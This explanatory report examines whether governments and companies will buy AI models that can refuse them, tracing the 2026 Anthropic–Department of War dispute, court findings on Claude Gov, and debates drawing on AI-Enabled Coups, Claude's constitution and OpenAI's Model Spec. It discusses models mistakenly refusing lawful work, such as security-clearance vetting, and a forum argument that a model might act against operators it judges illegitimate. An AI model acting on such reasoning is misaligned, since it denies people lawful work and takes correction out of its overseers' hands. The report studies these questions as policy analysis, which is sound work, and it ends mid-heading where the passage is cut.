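# Will governments and companies buy AI systems that can refuse them?

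## What it means for an AI system to refuse the organisation that runs it

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop large AI models and sell access to them to governments, armed forces and businesses. The buyer, known as the operator, builds the model into its own systems and decides what work to give it. Developers forbid some uses by contract, and they train their models to decline some requests no matter who makes them. In 2026 these limits led to an open break between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). The break raised the question of whether states, militaries and large companies will pay for AI systems that can refuse them, or will turn to suppliers whose models do anything the law allows.

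### Four places to stop a request

Suppose staff in a president's office have an AI agent, a model that works through long tasks with little supervision. They order it to search tax filings, travel records and social media posts and compile a file on each of three hundred people who have campaigned against the president.

The contract may forbid the job. Developers attach a usage policy to their models, a list of purposes for which the buyer promises not to use them. The president's staff would break that promise by giving the order, but the files would still pile up until someone found out and acted. Developers also run programs that scan incoming requests and flag or block the ones that look harmful, and these may catch the order. If they don't, the model itself may decline, because training has given it a built-in refusal, a tendency to turn down requests of this kind whatever the contract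 allows. The developer can also stop supplying a customer it no longer trusts at any time.

Which of these exist depends on the version of the model. The Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for US national security users, since March 2025. The department argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to establish what the company could do in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The table compares the court's findings on Claude Gov with the arrangement for ordinary customers.

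| Where a request could stop | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage policy | Standard list of forbidden uses | Shorter list, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Training | Alignment training, meant to make the model follow human values and intentions | Present before delivery, if at all; the court did not list what the model declines |
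| Supply | Anthropic can suspend a customer's account | Anthropic can withhold new models but cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed one |

Anthropic's part in a military deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, the model does not change with use, and Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software firm patches a program. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud providers then test with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests, and the department decides when a new model goes into service. Anthropic also cannot read the prompts that military users type.

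Very little of this would detect the files on the president's opponents. The military's version of the usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on the mass surveillance of Americans. Keeping files on three hundred named people may not count as "mass" surveillance. Even if it does, the monitoring software would record a score that Anthropic never sees, and the company would probably learn of the order from a whistleblower or a newspaper. It could then refuse to supply the next model, but the current one would keep working. During the 2026 negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it wanted another vendor, so ending supply would probably mean a handover that takes months.

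That leaves training, about which there is little evidence. The district court wrote that "some" of the commercial protections also exist on Claude Gov. When Anthropic announced the Gov models in June 2025, it advertised that they refuse less often when working with classified material. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit put more weight on training in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a related case it ruled on a month after the district court's decision. It found that restrictions Anthropic encodes in Claude had stopped tasks requested by government users more than once. At least one of these episodes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, as the district court had noted. Government users have therefore met built-in refusals, but this evidence doesn't establish whether Claude Gov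 would decline to compile the president's files.

### A contract limit and a built-in refusal are different products

A ministry's lawyers can read a usage policy before signing it, strike out clauses, and later interpret the rest for themselves. The policy has no effect on the model while it is being used, and any dispute happens afterwards, between people.

A refusal built into the model takes effect in the middle of a task, without anyone from the developer involved. The buyer can learn what the model will refuse only by testing it, and no set of tests can cover every order an agency will eventually give. The model also sometimes refuses by mistake. Staff who vet applicants for security clearances compile files from much the same records as an abusive dossier would use, so a model trained to refuse such dossiers may refuse to help them. These mistakes block lawful work that the developer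 meant to allow, so they hurt even buyers who have no wish to misuse the system.

Either limit can exist without the other. A government can win an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use a model for every purpose the law permits, and still receive a model that declines some lawful work. It can equally sign a strict usage policy and receive a fully obedient model in the strong sense, one that carries out every instruction, with only the government's own word to hold it back. (In a weaker sense a fully obedient model carries out every *lawful* instruction. Someone then has to judge what is lawful, and it matters a good deal whether that is the operator or the model.)

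In its court filings, the Department of War worried that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit the company's moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract allowed. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had done or planned this, and noted that the department tests every model before use. The worry still has some merit as a general concern about built-in refusals, because a buyer cannot remove a trained tendency by winning a negotiation.

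The published documents that describe a model's values give buyers and citizens little legal recourse. Anthropic trains Claude on a long text it calls a constitution. *Examining Constitutional AI*, from the Integrity Institute, describes that text as an alignment tool and not "a source of legal liability". A buyer would have trouble suing if the model refused more than the constitution suggests, as would a citizen if the model compiled a file on them in spite of the constitution.

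An AI system that can refuse could still give its buyer an override. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should always give reasons when it refuses, and that whether the user may overrule it should depend on the reason. The user cannot overrule a refusal if the task is impossible, and should not be allowed to if it would endanger bystanders. If the machine objects that a task is illegal, antisocial or unethical, they would let the user go ahead, provided that the user understands which norm the act violates and accepts liability for it.

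Letting users override a refusal by accepting liability is sensible when a taxi passenger wants an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital. It works badly for the president's staff, who would readily accept liability if they expected no prosecutor to act against them. Refusals over the use of power are unusual because the person with authority to override them is the person they are meant to restrain. Slavkovik and colleagues deny the override where bystanders are at risk, because bystanders cannot consent to the danger. They apply this exception only to physical safety, but the same reasoning could protect the three hundred people in the files, who have not consented either.

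### Why anyone wants a model that refuses on grounds of legitimacy

Most built-in refusals concern dangerous content. Claude will not help make a nerve agent, and it hardly matters who asks. A legitimacy-based refusal is one the model makes because the request would serve an unlawful or unaccountable use of power. A file about an opposition campaigner isn't dangerous in the way a recipe for a nerve agent is, and a journalist might gather half of it for a profile. An order to compile the file is objectionable because of who gave it, why, and who can hold them to account.

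*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, gives the main argument for such refusals. Its premise is that nobody rules alone. A president who wants to stay in power after losing an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to ignore the vote count, technicians to keep some networks running and shut down others, and clerks to work out whom to arrest. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak the plans, resign or deliberately do the job badly, and a leader who expects that may not try. Even established dictators need enough of their subordinates to cooperate.

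As AI systems become able to do the work of clerks, technicians and eventually soldiers, a leader needs fewer willing people. If the systems obey whoever runs the organisation, the leader may eventually need hardly anyone. People's ability to refuse orders, a check on power that no constitution ever had to write down, would then disappear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a head of state or a company's chief executive, systems with hidden loyalties that someone has built in, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. They recommend, among other remedies, that developers train models not to assist with a coup, whoever gives the order. Such a model would refuse where some of the people it replaced would have refused.

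The strength of this argument depends partly on when AI can do each kind of work. Today's models can do the reading, searching and drafting that the president's files require, for three hundred people as easily as for three, but they do not yet control streets. The files are therefore a better test of the argument than a military deployment, because the human check is likely to weaken first in surveillance and administration, where refusal was always quiet and hard to observe, and to last longer among people with guns.

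A harder problem is that copies of a model do not decide separately, as a thousand clerks would. Some clerks would comply and others would refuse, and a leader could not know in advance which. Every copy of a model has the same trained tendencies, so the copies will tend to all refuse or all comply, and the staff of the company that trained the model determine which. People alarmed that a president could act without the consent of officials may not find it much better that a private firm holds the veto. Human refusal also has a mixed record. Soldiers have refused to fire on crowds, and they have also mutinied against elected governments.

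One answer is to take the standard for refusal from outside the company. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on training AI systems to comply with law. They object that current methods mostly train systems to follow company policies or satisfy individual users, whereas democratic legislatures and courts make rules through a process that the public can scrutinise and accept. A model trained to comply with law would still refuse its operator, but it would base the refusal on a statute.

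This narrows the dispute but doesn't end it. The model would have to decide which jurisdiction's law applies and how to interpret it, and Kolt and colleagues treat both as open problems. They also call legal compliance a "lower bound" on good behaviour, and their argument for it assumes that legislatures and courts work properly. A leader dismantling those institutions can often get the law changed first. In some countries, compiling files on opponents from records the state already holds might already be legal.

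### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written about illegitimate power

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the courts that training on it makes Claude follow principles such as respect for "individual privacy and political freedom", as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit recorded. Anthropic writes in the constitution that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when the request comes from Anthropic. In a passage quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the company compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and to an employee who refuses to break antitrust law.

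Anthropic's constitution gives a reason for Claude to refuse that is close to the one in *AI-Enabled Coups*. It says that people seizing power have needed many others to cooperate, and that Claude should help block such attempts by refusing, as those others could. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether the power stays subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person acts openly. Helping with any attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy is also one of the few things the constitution absolutely prohibits.

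Three hundred files fall well short of that last threshold, so Claude would have to use judgment. The president won an election, which counts in favour of the request. The secrecy counts against it, and so does the purpose, since the files would help an incumbent escape the check that an opposition provides. But the agent may know none of this. OpenAI notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the rules it writes for its models, that a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. If the order came as "background research, list attached", a model that applied all three considerations faithfully might still comply.

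*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another gap, calling it "extremely unclear" how Claude should act when the parties who direct it are illegitimate. When Claude disagrees with Anthropic, the constitution limits it to conscientious objection, which means declining to take part. The post argues that no such limit clearly applies once Claude has strong reason to think that the wrong people are in charge. This matters to a government buyer because a model that works against its operator is a far more serious problem than one that only declines a task.

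Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and acknowledged on publication that some models it trains for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for US national security agencies, is a specialised model by any ordinary reading. Anthropic has therefore given no public assurance that the passage on illegitimate power, which bears on governments more than on any other customer, describes Claude Gov.

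OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out the company's approach to shaping model behaviour, instead ranks instructions in a chain of command. "Root" rules rank highest, and no customer can override them. They mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, physically harm people, break laws or undermine the chain of command. They are followed by rules that OpenAI can vary from one product to another, then instructions from the developer who builds on the model, then those from the end user, and finally defaults that anyone can change. A model should follow an instruction unless a higher-ranked rule or instruction forbids it.

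The Spec also contains "red-line principles", which state that OpenAI's models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and that OpenAI will not allow their use for "eroding participation in civic processes". The president's files come close to all three. But these principles are in the overview, which OpenAI addresses mainly to human readers, and the direct instructions to the model come afterwards. OpenAI's essay on the Model Spec explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An OpenAI model that works as intended would thus refuse the request for the files because a specific rule forbids them, whereas Claude is supposed to weigh whether the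 request is legitimate. For a buyer, a model that follows specific rules ought to be easier to predict, but it would miss abuses that nobody wrote a rule for.

OpenAI's wording is broader in scope than Anthropic's, though it leaves room for exceptions. The red lines apply "across all deployments" of its models. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), the Spec as a whole guides behaviour across ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which customers build on OpenAI's models. That description does not mention models on classified government networks. OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, not state power.

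OpenAI has a separate document for governments, the undated *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which fits the example better than anything in the Spec. It rules out domestic uses that retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, or that infer sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them. It also rules out helping officials get around elections, audits or oversight. The example's three hundred files on campaigners would breach at least the ban on retaliation.

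OpenAI makes looser promises about what it will do if there is a breach. It names contract terms, specifications of model behaviour and customer oversight as safeguards, and says the mix will depend on the use, the risks and what is feasible. It accepts that its own view into highly sensitive settings may "appropriately be limited", expects government oversight officials to watch how agencies use the models, and reserves the right to narrow, suspend or end a partnership. A built-in refusal is one possible safeguard, but OpenAI does not commit to including it in any particular deployment. Where it is missing, dealing with a breach is left to the overseers, some of whom may owe their jobs to the president who ordered the files.

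## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on the mass surveillance of Americans, were in the military's usage policy from the beginning. US intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and for more than a year the bans caused no recorded trouble. The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California covers most of what happened next. It quotes emails between the two sides and presents nearly all of its facts as undisputed. Press reports describe some conversations that left no written record, but they rely heavily on unnamed officials, and the two sides contradict each other about the most important ones.

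### A supplier in good standing

The Pentagon trusted Anthropic with secrets despite the bans. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets defence contractors, examined the company for 18 months, then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance so that it could support classified projects. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the federal government, cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. A month later the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to spread AI through the department. In August Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

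Anthropic told the court that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage restrictions. Many military users reached the model through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces. Claude was also the first AI model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

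### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. The department told Anthropic it would have to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two bans.

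On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The order appeared in a memorandum on AI strategy, under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and the order must have left him little room to compromise on anything except wording.

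Amodei defended the two bans on different grounds, which he later published in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He opposed fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, mainly because he argued that current models make too many mistakes and would endanger American troops and civilians. He did not object to the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the department had not accepted.

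The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population. Amodei argued that where such mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. So the ban on it would have to stay until Congress acted, while the first ban could be dropped as models improved. In the emails, Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

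The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. The department still would not sign two clauses ruling these out, partly because Parnell regarded mass surveillance as illegal by definition, whereas Amodei was worried about a kind that is legal. A promise to obey the law would therefore have settled the matter for Parnell but not for Amodei.

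The department also objected that the bans were vague. A senior administration official told Axios that there was considerable grey area about which uses they covered, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual cases with a supplier. That is a fair complaint about any ban that depends on a word like "mass", because somebody has to decide whether a particular database counts. Neither side wanted the other to make that decision.

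### Three months of emails

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The district court described the private talks as "consistently respectful". On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed guardrails in detail and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

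The two sides were making no progress. Michael wrote that the guardrails were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also told Amodei that the department drew no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. On 15 February, Amodei still hoped the dispute was a misunderstanding. He suggested in an email, excerpted in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), that some of Anthropic's intent may have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

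By then the argument was also public. Amodei had published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he repeated his views to the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", and news reports connected his remark to the talks with Anthropic. In their emails, both negotiators complained about the publicity.

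### Did Anthropic ask for an "approval role"?

The most serious accusation against Anthropic is that it wanted a say in military operations while they were under way. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said in a later declaration that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to him, Anthropic's leaders told him at the meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans.

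Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question about using Anthropic's models while hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. In another account, probably of the same conversation, the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile, and a defence official quoted Amodei as replying, "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence, as We Got This Covered's *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a ‘God Complex’* reported.

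The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even by Michael's account, Anthropic was offering to relax a ban in an emergency, which would leave the department better off than a ban with no exceptions. An officer with a few minutes to stop a missile would still reasonably hate this arrangement, but a clumsy procedure for exceptions to two bans is much narrower than a general right to approve operations. The accusation also depends heavily on Michael's word. He held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to financial disclosures that The Next Web mentions, though Amodei also had a commercial interest in being believed.

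Missile defence is a hard case for the ban on autonomous weapons. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to choose its targets and fire faster than a person can react, so it comes close to Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon. If Anthropic had agreed to missile defence, as it said it had, the ban already needed an exception, and others would probably have followed.

### The Venezuela operation

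In early January 2026 US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. The military reportedly used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. According to the senior official who spoke to Axios, an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the department, or with its industry partners beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

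The district court examined an incident that fits this description, though it did not name the operation or the vendor. Michael had declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the propriety of Claude's use. The court noted that the department's files do not record whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or about Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei assured it that the company had no objection.

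Neither ban covered the raid. Michael's memorandum describes the use that Anthropic questioned as "clearly permitted" under the existing contract, so the incident can't have been about what the contract allowed. Michael explained why it alarmed him on the All-In podcast in March, Fortune (2026) reported. He wondered what would have happened if the software had gone down, or if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation of this kind, with American troops at risk. He took that fear to Hegseth.

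### Two threats that contradict each other

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, along with Michael and several other senior department officials. The court relied on an undisputed account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who also attended. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he also brought up the claim about Palantir and the Maduro raid, which Amodei denied.

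Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. The designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Press accounts differed on exactly what Hegseth had threatened. One person close to the discussion told Michigan Public (2026) that he had raised cancelling the $200 million contract, a much milder step than the other two.

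Amodei called the two main threats "inherently contradictory", and as claims about Anthropic they are. A designation would mean that Claude was too dangerous to have in military systems, while compulsion would mean that the military could not do without it. The threats were compatible as bargaining tactics, since either one would have ended Anthropic's ability to set terms. It is hard to believe that the threat of designation came from a fear of sabotage, because an official who seriously suspected a supplier of planning to sabotage its software would be unlikely to consider forcing the supplier to keep delivering it.

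### The refusal and the orders of 27 February

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to drop the two exceptions. He acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it could choose contractors that suited it. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that, to its knowledge, the exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. He repeated his offer to help the department change suppliers and promised to keep Claude available for as long as that took.

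Anthropic and the department were still exchanging drafts. On the morning of the deadline, Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the department had made what it called a "best and final" offer. Anthropic turned it down. Amodei had told Michael that the department's language seemed to "completely remove our redlines", according to The Next Web.

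At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Department of War, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. The order also affected agencies outside national security. Within a week, the Treasury was ending its use of Claude and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access.

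A little over an hour after the president's post, Hegseth published his own on X. He wrote that the department required unrestricted access to Anthropic's models "for every LAWFUL purpose" and that the company's true objective was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, effective immediately. Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplied the military from using Claude even for unrelated work. Anthropic would continue serving the department for up to six months, until a "more patriotic" replacement was ready.

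### The designation and the "very close" email

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed off his four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result, and Hegseth made the written determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. It was much narrower than the post on X, since its legal effect was to exclude Anthropic from supplying national security systems, as a contractor or a subcontractor. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), a statement published the next day, Amodei told customers that the designation covered Claude only where they used it as a direct part of a contract with the department. (The department had designated Anthropic under a second statute as well. In the lawsuits that followed, the district court struck down the first designation and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld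 the second.)

Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day the letter arrived. That morning he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, thanked him for being fast and wrote "I think we are very close here". He said he hoped the attached wording would work, because he was running out of time. Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic in his memorandum as a "hostile" party whose conduct had become "an unacceptable national security threat".

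Michael may have hurried because he had no control over when Hegseth acted and hoped that a signed contract would allow the department to withdraw the designation. That would be an innocent reason for his hurry, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic could go from potential saboteur on Monday to acceptable supplier on Wednesday, with only some contract wording still to settle. The district court concluded that the government was negotiating with the company privately while punishing it publicly, and that it would plausibly have made a quiet deal once the punishment was over.

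No deal followed. Also on 4 March, the press published an internal memo that Amodei had written to his staff within hours of the 27 February orders. In it he called the safeguards in a new Pentagon deal with OpenAI "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying. Amodei apologised for its tone on 5 March and wrote that talks over the previous several days had been productive. Michael then said on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. The leak may have ended any remaining chance of a settlement, but it can't have caused the designation, which Hegseth had already signed.

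### A contract dispute, with a fear of refusal behind it

The two sides failed to agree on contract language about two uses of Claude, not on how to handle a model that had refused an order in combat. Michael's story about Venezuela contains no refusal, only the thought that one might happen next time, and Amodei told Hegseth that the bans had never prevented the Pentagon from doing its work. The district court found that the department had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with its operations. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had nothing to do with combat.

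Yet officials worried about built-in refusals both before and after the break. The senior official who complained to Axios in February about negotiating individual cases also complained that Claude might "unexpectedly block" some applications. Within days of the designation, Michael argued that the model itself was the problem. In remarks quoted by Semafor, he said he did not want the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had a "policy bias based on their constitution, their culture, their people". He said Boeing could use Claude for commercial jets but not for fighters, because he did not trust its outputs.

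No contract clause can answer that objection, and the court took the department's later argument about secret alterations to the model as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have saved the company. That is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, in which Hegseth asked only that the company sign. Officials' demands while a deal was still possible are probably better evidence of their priorities than their lawyers' arguments after it failed. By that measure, officials in February worried more about who set the terms than about built-in refusal.

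The case is therefore strong evidence about contract limits. The department was prepared to lose a model that its secretary had called exquisite rather than promise not to do two things that its spokesman said it did not want to do. The evidence about built-in refusals is weaker and points in two directions. A buyer that will not tolerate a ban it could break without Anthropic finding out seems unlikely to welcome a refusal that stops the work. On the other hand, the department had used Claude Gov for nearly a year, with whatever tendencies to refuse its training had left, and its recorded complaints were about the usage policy. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, the department would have had its clause and kept using the same model.

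## The case for models that do whatever the law allows

The Pentagon's supporters want a model that carries out every lawful instruction, with no extra limits from its developer. They argue that elected officials should decide how the country uses force, that commanders need tools that work every time, and that a supplier that has objected once may train its objections into the next model. They tend not to separate these arguments, but the one about elected officials applies mainly to bans in contracts, while the one about reliability applies mainly to refusals trained into the model.

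### Who decides how the country fights

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote for the institute that the people who define the terms of war should be "those most accountable to the American people", not "profit-seeking corporations". He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

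Officials made the same point more bluntly. In his post of 27 February, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote that operational control belonged to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company". In a podcast interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), Michael compared Claude to an aircraft and said he had told Anthropic, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to."

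This argument applies even if Amodei is right about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its chief executive. Another supplier might use the same power to forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, or to check whether a rival is keeping an arms treaty. Many people who admired Amodei's stand would be appalled.

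The argument is stronger when the state has only one supplier. Michael said on the podcast that the department had been "single-threaded on this one vendor", and Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported defence leaders' alarm when they realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. A sole supplier that forbids a use comes close to setting public policy, whereas the same ban from one of five suppliers would be a nuisance. The institute's chief legal officer, O’Neill (2026), had this situation in mind in April when complaining, in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, that Anthropic wanted to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it".

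But accountable officials had accepted Anthropic's bans. Michael blamed the restrictions on the Biden administration, yet both bans were in force in July 2025, when Hegseth's department signed its agreement with Anthropic. Accountable officials make decisions partly by signing contracts. If their successors regret the terms, they can renegotiate or stop buying, as Michael was trying to do.

It is also unclear which lawful operations the bans would have stopped, since defence officials said both uses were already illegal, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Their real objection must then have been to a company having any say in whether an unclear case is lawful.

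In practice, an agency's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows. In classified work, theirs may be the only legal opinion, since the people affected do not know enough to sue. The Justice Department's defense of the government's treatment of Anthropic suggests how far such opinions can stretch. The judge asked whether ending a contract purely to stop "public criticism of the President" would violate the First Amendment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government's counsel would not answer yes or no.

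Hegseth's post of 27 February is a better test, because the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the post's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. They asked the court to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote. Suppose an official had given the post to an AI agent that afternoon and told it to list every contractor paying for Claude, so that the department could drop them. A model that follows only lawful instructions should have stopped, or at least asked what authority it was acting under, while one that leaves questions of law to its operator would have completed the list. An "any lawful use" clause does not determine which kind of model the department gets.

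Human officials were not much of a check that week either. Under a separate order from the president, State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", with the explanation "per POTUS".

Elected officials get their authority over the armed forces from the law, so the accountability argument supports obeying the law rather than whoever holds office. A model built on that principle would sometimes refuse the Secretary of War. Thayer could fairly reply that such a model has to interpret the law, and that the company that trained it will have shaped its interpretation. A private firm's reading of a statute has no more democratic authority than its values do. That is a good reason to leave close questions to courts, inspectors and Congress, but a weak reason to build a model that will carry out an order no lawyer would defend.

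### What an "operational veto" would be

In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael recast the argument about accountability as one about security. He wrote that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on terms that restricted the department "beyond the limitations imposed by law", and claimed that this alone met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Sharon Swingle, the Justice Department lawyer who argued the case in the D.C. Circuit on 19 May, repeated the phrase "operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

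"Veto" is a poor word for contract terms. Anthropic could not use a usage policy to block an operation, because it has no technical means of enforcing the policy. At most it could complain afterwards or stop selling.

Michael also warned in the memorandum of a more literal veto, in which Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he declared to the court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do something of the kind. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Anthropic had shown by then that it had no such access, and its lawyers called the idea of a veto over deployed models "demonstrably false", Law & Crime reported.

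Training is different, because a model that declines a task does stop it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit relied on this when it ruled for the department. But Anthropic would have to decide on a trained refusal months in advance, without knowing the operation, and could not lift it even if the president asked. Anthropic described its two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions, and a trained refusal is general in the same way. That makes it less of an intrusion into command than Michael suggested. However, for an officer who needs the model to work in the next two minutes, it is worse than a veto held by a person, who could be persuaded to lift it.

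### A tool that may decline in the middle of an operation

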